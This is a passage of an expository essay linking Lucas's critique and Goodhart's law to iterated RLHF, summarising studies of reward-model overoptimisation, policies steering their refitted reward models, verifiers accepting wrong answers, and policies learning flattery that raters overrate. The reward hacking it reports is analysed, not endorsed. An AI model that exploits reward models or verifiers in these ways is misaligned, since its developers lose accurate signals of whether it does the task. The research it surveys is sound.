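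These findings are compatible if expectations adjust slowly in labour markets and quickly in bond markets. Lucas expected slow adaptation in most cases. Three years may have been too short for wage-setters to believe in the new policy, while bond traders had money at stake every day. The long records have a different weakness, because a world war also began in 1914 and changed much more than monetary policy. Blanchard's result suggests that a government planning a few quarters ahead can still use an old Phillips curve for a while after a change of policy, but it does not support using the curve to choose a permanent rate of inflation.

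### Goodhart's law in a regression

Goodhart later returned to his law with a formal model in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023). In it, a statistician fits a linear model to unmanipulated data and publishes the model. Future applicants then raise their features, at a known cost, to get a higher prediction, but their outcomes don't change.

Suppose the model puts weights of 0.6 and 0.8 on two features, and raising a feature by an amount a costs a². Each applicant raises the first feature by 0.3 and the second by 0.4. This inflates every prediction by 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5, at a cost of 0.25 per applicant. Lowering the intercept by 0.5 makes the predictions accurate again. But the weights still reward manipulation, so each applicant continues to incur the cost of 0.25 without gaining anything.

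If the cost depends on the percentage change instead, the statistician has to correct the weights. Suppose raising a feature x by a share r costs r²x and the honest weight is 0.6. The statistician should publish a weight of 0.483, because applicants will then raise the feature by about 24%, and 0.483 × 1.24 is about 0.6. For other costs, Hennessy and Goodhart propose a general procedure. For each candidate model, the statistician alters the honest data as applicants facing that model would, then chooses the candidate with the lowest loss on the altered data. This applies Lucas's remedy, with the cost of manipulation as the structural parameter.

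Plain refitting would also have worked in both examples. In the first, a single refit to the manipulated data lowers the intercept by 0.5 and leaves the weights unchanged. In the second, successive refits give weights of 0.6, 0.462, 0.488 and 0.482, which approach the correct value. Refitting works here because all applicants face the same costs, so the original features can be recovered exactly from the manipulated ones. In the simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, people's costs differed, and refitting failed.

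Hennessy and Goodhart also calculate what manipulation costs society. When the cost of a change is quadratic, applicants' spending is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so a heavier penalty on large weights reduces it. A statistician who cares only about accuracy chooses too light a penalty. Averaging different models also reduces spending. If one model has a weight of 1 on the first feature only and another has a weight of 1 on the second only, their average costs applicants half as much as either model alone.

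### The comparison with refitted models

Sargent's government is in much the same position as a lender that refits a credit score. Its planned inflation determines the data, as the lender's deployed model does. The self-confirming equilibrium corresponds to a performatively stable model, and zero inflation corresponds to the optimum of a Stackelberg leader.

The comparison is less exact for the loss. The government's fitted line has the same performative risk at every level of planned inflation, because the remaining error comes only from random shocks to unemployment. The harm appears only in u² + π², which the regression doesn't minimize. The monetary case is therefore closest to the earlier examples of goals that the loss leaves out.

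Expectations about the future cause a more serious mismatch with the convergence theorems, as with the broker who held back forged letters. In Lucas's tax example, the same credit has a much larger effect if firms expect it to end next year, so the data depend on the whole policy rule, not only on the policy now in force. The theorems also assume that the learner wants an accurate fit, but Goodhart points out that authorities who have set a target may want to appear successful and may overlook manipulation that helps them do so.

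A lender can also usually experiment more easily. It can give a random tenth of its applicants a different score and compare the results, whereas a central bank has one economy and sets one rate of inflation. To experiment, a government in the self-confirming equilibrium would also have to accept a loss that, by its own estimates, would double from 50 to 100. The lender's advantage shrinks if applicants respond to what they hear about the score in general rather than to the version applied to them, because a trial on a tenth of applicants would then not show how people would respond to a full release.

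## Retraining reward models on the outputs of the policies they train

The developer of a language model refits to the behaviour of a single responder, which it also trains. The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and one round of it has three steps:

1. The policy writes two answers to each of many prompts, and a rater picks the better answer in each pair.
2. The developer fits a reward model to the rater's choices.
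3. The developer trains the policy to get higher scores from the reward model, with a penalty of weight τ for moving away from its starting point.

Iterated RLHF repeats these steps, so each new reward model is trained on the answers of a policy that was trained against the previous one. The developer refits the reward model, so its parameters φ take the place of θ. The distribution map D(φ) gives the distribution of labelled answers from the policy trained against φ.

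*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, by Lorenz Wolf, Robert Kirk and Mirco Musolesi, sets out this mapping in an appendix. A reward model is performatively stable if the developer can train a policy against it, label that policy's answers, refit, and get the same reward model back. Wolf and colleagues conclude that a policy would not overoptimize such a reward model. This holds for the answers the policy gives if the best available fit is accurate, but the policy may still be missing better answers.

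The developer has more control over this loop than a lender has over its own. The developer sets how heavily the policy is penalized for changing, can restart the policy from an earlier state, and can choose which answers to label.

### The assumptions one by one

Reward models usually learn from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model. If r is the score, the probability that a rater prefers answer y to answer y′ is

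$$\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. Its curvature in the score difference is 0.25 when the scores are equal but only 0.007 when they differ by 5, and raising every score by the same amount doesn't change the loss. The loss is therefore not strongly convex unless the developer adds a penalty on large parameters.

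With a neural network, the loss is not even convex. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) computed the curvature of a small network's squared-error loss at 81 points during training and found that the loss curved downward in at least one direction at every point.

Harder optimization can also make the comparisons less informative. In the earlier example, a pair of answers is informative about the trick only if exactly one contains it. This is true of half the pairs when the policy uses the trick half the time, but of only 4% when it uses the trick in 98% of its answers. A lower τ can therefore both flatten the average loss and make the policy more sensitive. Gauthier and colleagues compare each new answer with one from a fixed reference policy. If the reference policy uses the trick half the time, half the pairs remain informative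 however often the new policy uses it.

The penalty that Wolf and colleagues used was far too weak for the convergence theorem. In their language-model experiment, Gauthier and colleagues had the policy write eight answers and trained it on the one with the highest score. Choosing the best of eight makes any particular answer at most eight times as likely as it would be in a single draw, which limits how far the policy can move in one round. But when two answers have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in those scores can still reverse which one is chosen.

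D(φ) exists only if the policy's answers depend on the latest reward model alone, apart from randomness in training. This holds if the developer restarts each round of training from the same base policy. If training continues from the previous policy, the answers also depend on earlier reward models, and the stricter conditions for populations with memory apply.

The theorems also require accurate labels. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes training a policy against an automatic verifier that makes mistakes when accepting or rejecting answers. The policy's acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while its share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The same pattern appeared in all five runs. Fitting a reward model to that verifier's verdicts would not have helped, because the verifier accepted almost everything the policy had learned to write.

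The one-step result applies only if the reward model can represent what the raters want. If it can't, each refit has to trade accuracy on some answers against accuracy on others, and the best compromise changes with the policy.

### Four rounds with a simulated rater

Wolf and colleagues ran the loop for four rounds. They used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters as the rater and treated its scores as the truth, so the labels were accurate by definition. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the refitted reward models had 70 million or 160 million.

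In each round, the policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a dataset of instructions, and the gold model chose between them. Wolf and colleagues then trained a new reward model from the same initial checkpoint and trained the policy against it. Nearly every configuration ran with eight random seeds. They varied three choices:

- **Data:** the latest round only, all rounds pooled, or a sample from all rounds that kept the total constant.
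- **Reward function:** the latest reward model, the average or the minimum of the scores from all reward models so far, or one model with their averaged parameters.
- **Starting policy:** the base policy, the latest policy, or a point between the latest policy and the one from which it had started.

They plotted the gold score against the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base policy, measured in nats. For an answer of 256 tokens, the longest allowed, 200 nats is about 0.8 per token, so the trained policy makes each token it writes about 2.2 times as likely, on average, as the base policy does.

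| Round | Restarting from the base policy | Continuing from the latest policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | gold score falls below zero beyond about 200 nats | the same, since both start from the base policy |
| 2 | pooling is already the best way to combine data | the policy overoptimizes again |
| 3 | gains shrink after this round for most methods | average gold score no higher than zero |
| 4 | gold score stays positive even at high divergence, with slight overoptimization | average gold score still no higher than zero |

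Restarting each round from the base policy was the most robust choice, and it makes the response memoryless, as the original convergence theorem requires. But it also discards what the previous policy learned, which limits how far optimization can go. When training continued from the latest policy, the answers became less varied, which left later rounds with little to optimize. Starting from an intermediate point improved results steadily on average but could not recover runs that had badly overoptimized.

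Refitting on the pooled data from all rounds is follow-the-leader, while using only the latest round is ordinary refitting. Pooling gave the highest gold scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Regret theory explains little of this advantage over so few rounds, because even for a strongly convex loss, the earlier bound for follow-the-leader falls by only 40% between the first round and the fourth.

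A simpler explanation is that by round four, pooling had four times as much data, and more data reduces overoptimization anyway. The sampling method, which mixed the rounds without increasing the total amount of data, did only slightly better than using the latest round alone. So most of pooling's advantage probably came from the amount of data.

The best evidence for premise 1 of the reply to Goodhart's law comes from the runs that used only the latest round's data. In these runs, the reward models in rounds one and four learned from the same number of prompts, but only the first-round policy collapsed at high divergence. Labels on a trained policy's answers were more useful than the same number of labels on the base policy's answers.

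Combining reward models made little difference when they had 70 million parameters. By the fourth round, averaging the scores of 160-million-parameter models or taking the minimum worked nearly as well as pooling. Larger reward models did better throughout, so some of the remaining overoptimization is probably due to the small models' limits.

Average scores show only part of the problem, because training pushes a policy toward the answers with the highest scores. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the whole distribution of scores from each refitted model with the distribution from the gold model, after putting both on the same scale. In every round, the distributions diverged again once the policy had moved far from the base policy, and they diverged fastest in the first round.

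Four rounds are too few to show whether the reward models converge. Even if the gap between the learned and gold scores on the policy's answers shrinks over those rounds, the models could still cycle later. The simulated rater is also easier to satisfy than people are, because its scores are correct by definition and so no answer can mislead it.

### A policy that anticipates the refit

Gauthier and colleagues treat the policy as the leader in a Stackelberg game and the reward model as the follower. This matches the earlier result on order of play, because the reward model refits fully to each policy. Standard training, however, treats the current reward model as fixed.

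A one-dimensional version of their linear example shows why this can matter. Suppose a policy chooses how much detail y to include in its answers, and the true utility is

$$U(y)=10\,e^{-0.3(y-3)^2}$$

which peaks at y = 3. The reward model can only give a score proportional to the detail, r = wy. The policy also pays a penalty of 0.1y² for moving away from zero, so its best response to w is y = 5w. The developer labels the policy's answers and moves w a small step towards the value that fits them, U(y)/y.

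The loop settles at y = 4.67, where the score and the true utility are both 4.35. The reward model therefore scores the policy's answers accurately, but their utility is less than half the maximum. At y = 3, the accurate weight would be 10/3, which is high enough that it would lead the policy to add much more detail.

A policy optimized with the refit taken into account would maximize U(y) − 0.1y², because refitting eventually gives any y a score of U(y). The maximum is at a y of about 2.9, where utility is nearly 10.

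In general, let J(π, φ) be the objective of a policy π under reward model φ, and let φ*(π) be the reward model that results from refitting to that policy's answers. The full gradient of the policy's objective has two parts:

$$\frac{dJ}{d\pi}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial\pi}+\frac{\partial J}{\partial\varphi}\,\frac{d\varphi^*}{d\pi}$$

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. The second, which Gauthier and colleagues call the parameter-steering gradient, measures how the policy's answers affect its future score. At y = 4.67 in the example, the ordinary term is zero, so standard training stops. The steering term is −5.3, which means adding detail would lower the score after the next refit.

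Gauthier and colleagues use the term "alignment collapse" for the failure to reach the leader's optimum. In their account, the policy moves towards answers that the reward model overrates, and by the time a refit corrects those scores, the policy has moved on to other overrated answers.

### Why foresight corrects errors

The steering term is hard to calculate for a large model because it requires inverting the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Gauthier and colleagues use an approximation that considers only how training on an answer changes that answer's own score. Under the squared loss ½(r − U)², the gradient in φ is (r − U)∇r. A training step of size η therefore changes the parameters by −η(r − U)∇r and the score by about

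$$-\eta\,(r-U)\,\|\nabla r\|^2$$

The refit lowers the scores of overrated answers and raises those of underrated ones. Gauthier and colleagues leave out η, multiply this change by a chosen weight, and add the result to the current score.

Suppose answer A has a score of 8 and a true utility of 3, while answer B has 7 for both. Standard training favors A. If the weight is 0.5 and ‖∇r‖² is 1, the corrected scores are 8 − 0.5 × 5 = 5.5 for A and 7 for B, so the policy now favors B.

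This "relaxed" correction needs the true utility, which developers usually don't have. A second version estimates the correction from how the reward model's predictions changed in its last update. In the paper's language-model experiment, this estimate had the right sign for about 93% of candidate answers.

Gauthier and colleagues assume accurate labels, but their formula can be extended to labels with errors. If raters report U + b instead of U, refitting moves the score towards U + b, and the correction becomes

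$$-(r-U-b)\,\|\nabla r\|^2$$

Retraining favours answers that increase b, the amount by which raters overrate an answer. Suppose a plain answer has a true utility of 7, a flattering one has a true utility of 5, and both currently score 6. If retraining moves each score halfway to its label, accurate labels raise the plain answer to 6.5 and lower the flattering one to 5.5. But if raters overrate flattery by 3, the flattering answer rises to 7, and the policy chooses it.

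A short-sighted policy would start to exploit the raters' error only after a refit had built it into the score. A policy with foresight can start earlier, once its estimate of the correction reflects that error. When the reward model matches the mistaken labels, r equals U + b and the correction disappears. Foresight therefore moves the policy towards whatever the labels reward, which is the true goal only if the labels are accurate.

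### Reward-model capacity and the Llama test

Short-sighted training doesn't always lead to collapse. Gauthier and colleagues ran 4,000 rounds of standard training in a simulation where the policy chooses a point in ten dimensions and the true utility has a sharp peak. When the reward model had two hidden layers of 32 units each, the policy stayed far from the peak. Widening the layers to 256 units largely eliminated this collapse.

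Keeping every past answer in the training data also let the small network guide the policy close to the peak, but keeping only the latest 500 answers did not reliably help. Both findings fit the one-step result for accurate labels. In the example about detail, a reward model that could represent the peak and had data from both sides of it would lead even a short-sighted policy to about 2.9. The benefit of keeping old data is also consistent with the advantage Wolf and colleagues found for pooling.

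Gauthier and colleagues also tested their method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion parameters. For each of 500 prompts, the policy wrote eight answers and trained on the one with the highest score, with or without a correction. A frozen language model, the oracle, then compared this answer with a reference answer, and the result was used to train only the final layer of the reward model.

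Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, judged the trained policies' answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The table compares each corrected version with standard training.

| Source of the correction | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oracle labels | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| changes in the reward model | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

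The larger advantage is difficult to interpret because some of it may come from having more labels. Standard training used the oracle only to compare the chosen answer with the reference answer, whereas the corrected version also used it to assess all eight candidates. A developer who could label every candidate could also use those labels to choose among them directly.

The oracle is also a frozen copy of the policy's starting model, and it prefers answers to which that model assigns high probability. The correction therefore pulls the policy back towards its starting point, much as a higher τ would. The published comparisons don't include the starting model, so they don't show whether standard training made the answers worse or the correction made them better.

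The version without oracle labels avoids the first problem, but the evidence for it is weaker. Its one-sided p-value is 0.029, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. Each version also comes from a single training run. Neither correction noticeably changed general ability. All three policies scored about 49% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

### Answers the policy never gives

Refitting to the policy's own answers can miss better ones. Let r(π) and U(π) be the average score and true utility of a policy's answers, and let π* be the policy with the highest utility. The trained policy π then falls short of the best one by

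$$U(\pi^*)-U(\pi)=\big[U(\pi^*)-r(\pi^*)\big]+\big[r(\pi^*)-r(\pi)\big]+\big[r(\pi)-U(\pi)\big]$$

The middle bracket is zero or negative if π has the highest score available. The last bracket measures how much the reward model overrates the current answers, which a refit can correct. The first bracket measures how much it underrates the best answers, and the policy produces no data on those answers if it never gives them.

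For example, suppose the best answer has a utility of 9 but a score of 4, while the policy gives an answer with a utility of 5 and a score of 6. The shortfall in utility is 5 − 2 + 1 = 4, where 5 is how much the best answer is underscored, 2 is the gap between the two scores, and 1 is how much the current answer is overscored. A refit lowers the current answer's score to 5, which is still above 4, so the policy keeps giving it. The shortfall remains 4, although the reward model now accurately scores the answers the policy gives.

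Online preference learning treats this as a problem of exploration. A standard approach is to add a bonus to the scores of answers about which the labels provide little information. If the bonus is always large enough to keep the score at or above the true utility, the first bracket is zero or negative. Each round's shortfall is then at most the overestimate for the answers given in that round, and new labels reduce this overestimate. The learner's total shortfall, or regret, stays low if these overestimates shrink quickly enough.

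This argument makes three strong assumptions: the reward-model class contains the true utility, the raters' choices follow a known rule such as Bradley–Terry, and training finds the policy with the highest score. If raters systematically prefer flattering answers, exploration helps the policy find the most effective flattery. The exploration bonus also steers the policy towards answers whose scores are least reliable, which is riskier in a product that people already use than in a laboratory.

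Gauthier and colleagues cite theoretical work on online RLHF by Xiong and colleagues and practical methods by Dong and colleagues, both from 2024. Gauthier and colleagues argue that standard analyses do not capture the feedback loop that a short-sighted policy creates.

The earlier result on stable mixtures needs weaker assumptions but gives a weaker guarantee. If the reward model is a weighted sum of fixed features, the Bradley–Terry loss is a logistic loss on the difference between two answers' features, so the earlier bound for the online Newton step applies. With 1,000 features, reaching a tolerance of 0.1 takes about 117,000 comparisons, ignoring constants. The guarantee covers prediction errors on the answers the policies gave, not the utility of those answers.

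### Changing an incomplete proxy

A designer can change what the proxy measures instead of collecting more labels. Under the conditions described earlier, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a local guarantee for this approach. If the proxy includes the J attributes with the highest marginal value and treats the others as fixed at their current levels, there is a region around the current state in which any efficient change that raises the proxy also raises the true utility. The human has to correct the proxy before the robot leaves this region.

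The guarantee doesn't apply when the J + 1 most valuable attributes have the same marginal value. In the earlier recommender example, suppose the proxy can include two attributes, and revenue, engagement and diversity are all at 3 while community well-being is at 8.5. The total is 17.5, below the maximum of 20. But the three scarce attributes have the same marginal value, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that including any two of them will help.

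If the robot can leave unnamed attributes unchanged, the human should instead name the scarcest attribute and the most abundant one. Naming revenue and well-being moves both to 6.4 and raises the total to 18.8. Naming engagement and revenue next moves both to 5 and raises the total to 19.4. Naming diversity and well-being then brings all four attributes to 5 and the total to 20. In general, this procedure converges to the best state if utility is concave and the feasible set is convex, because the robot then can't get stuck at a lower local maximum.

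In RLHF, the penalty for moving away from the starting policy is a rough substitute for both a robot that acts slowly and one that leaves other attributes alone. The requirement that the human know the value of unnamed attributes is harder to meet, because a rater comparing two answers can judge only what is visible in them and may miss an invented source or a security flaw in code.

### Larger policies and longer conversations

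The policies in both refitting experiments were small. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on larger policies trained against a weak verifier on medical questions. The verifier gave similar scores to policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, while a separate panel of judges scored the larger ones higher. All three still exploited the verifier's errors, so in this setting the problem was not limited to small models.

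This exploitation did modest damage. The checkpoint with the verifier's highest score, which came at the end of training, had a consensus score between 0.45% and 1.81% below the best one. The loss was much larger in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, where almost all the final answers were wrong. The damage therefore depends heavily on the verifier and the task, and a larger policy that exploits the verifier need not do worse on the true goal. These results concern optimization against a given verifier and do not cover refitting it.

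Another approach is to add explicit penalties to the learned score. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) tests one such method, Dynalize, in which a judge checks the policy's replies against a changing set of penalties. In one experiment, the policy wrote up to four replies in each conversation with a simulated patient. Its reward was the average score of those replies, reduced once for each distinct penalty they triggered.

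Without the penalties, the policy exploited the same patterns as it had in single replies. In longer conversations, the reward model's input also includes the policy's earlier replies, so a habit such as starting with "Okay" becomes part of the context for scoring the next reply. The results suggest that the penalties still work in this setting. However, they can cover only patterns that the developer or an automated judge has recognized, whereas new labels can lower the score of a bad answer even when nobody has identified the pattern behind it.
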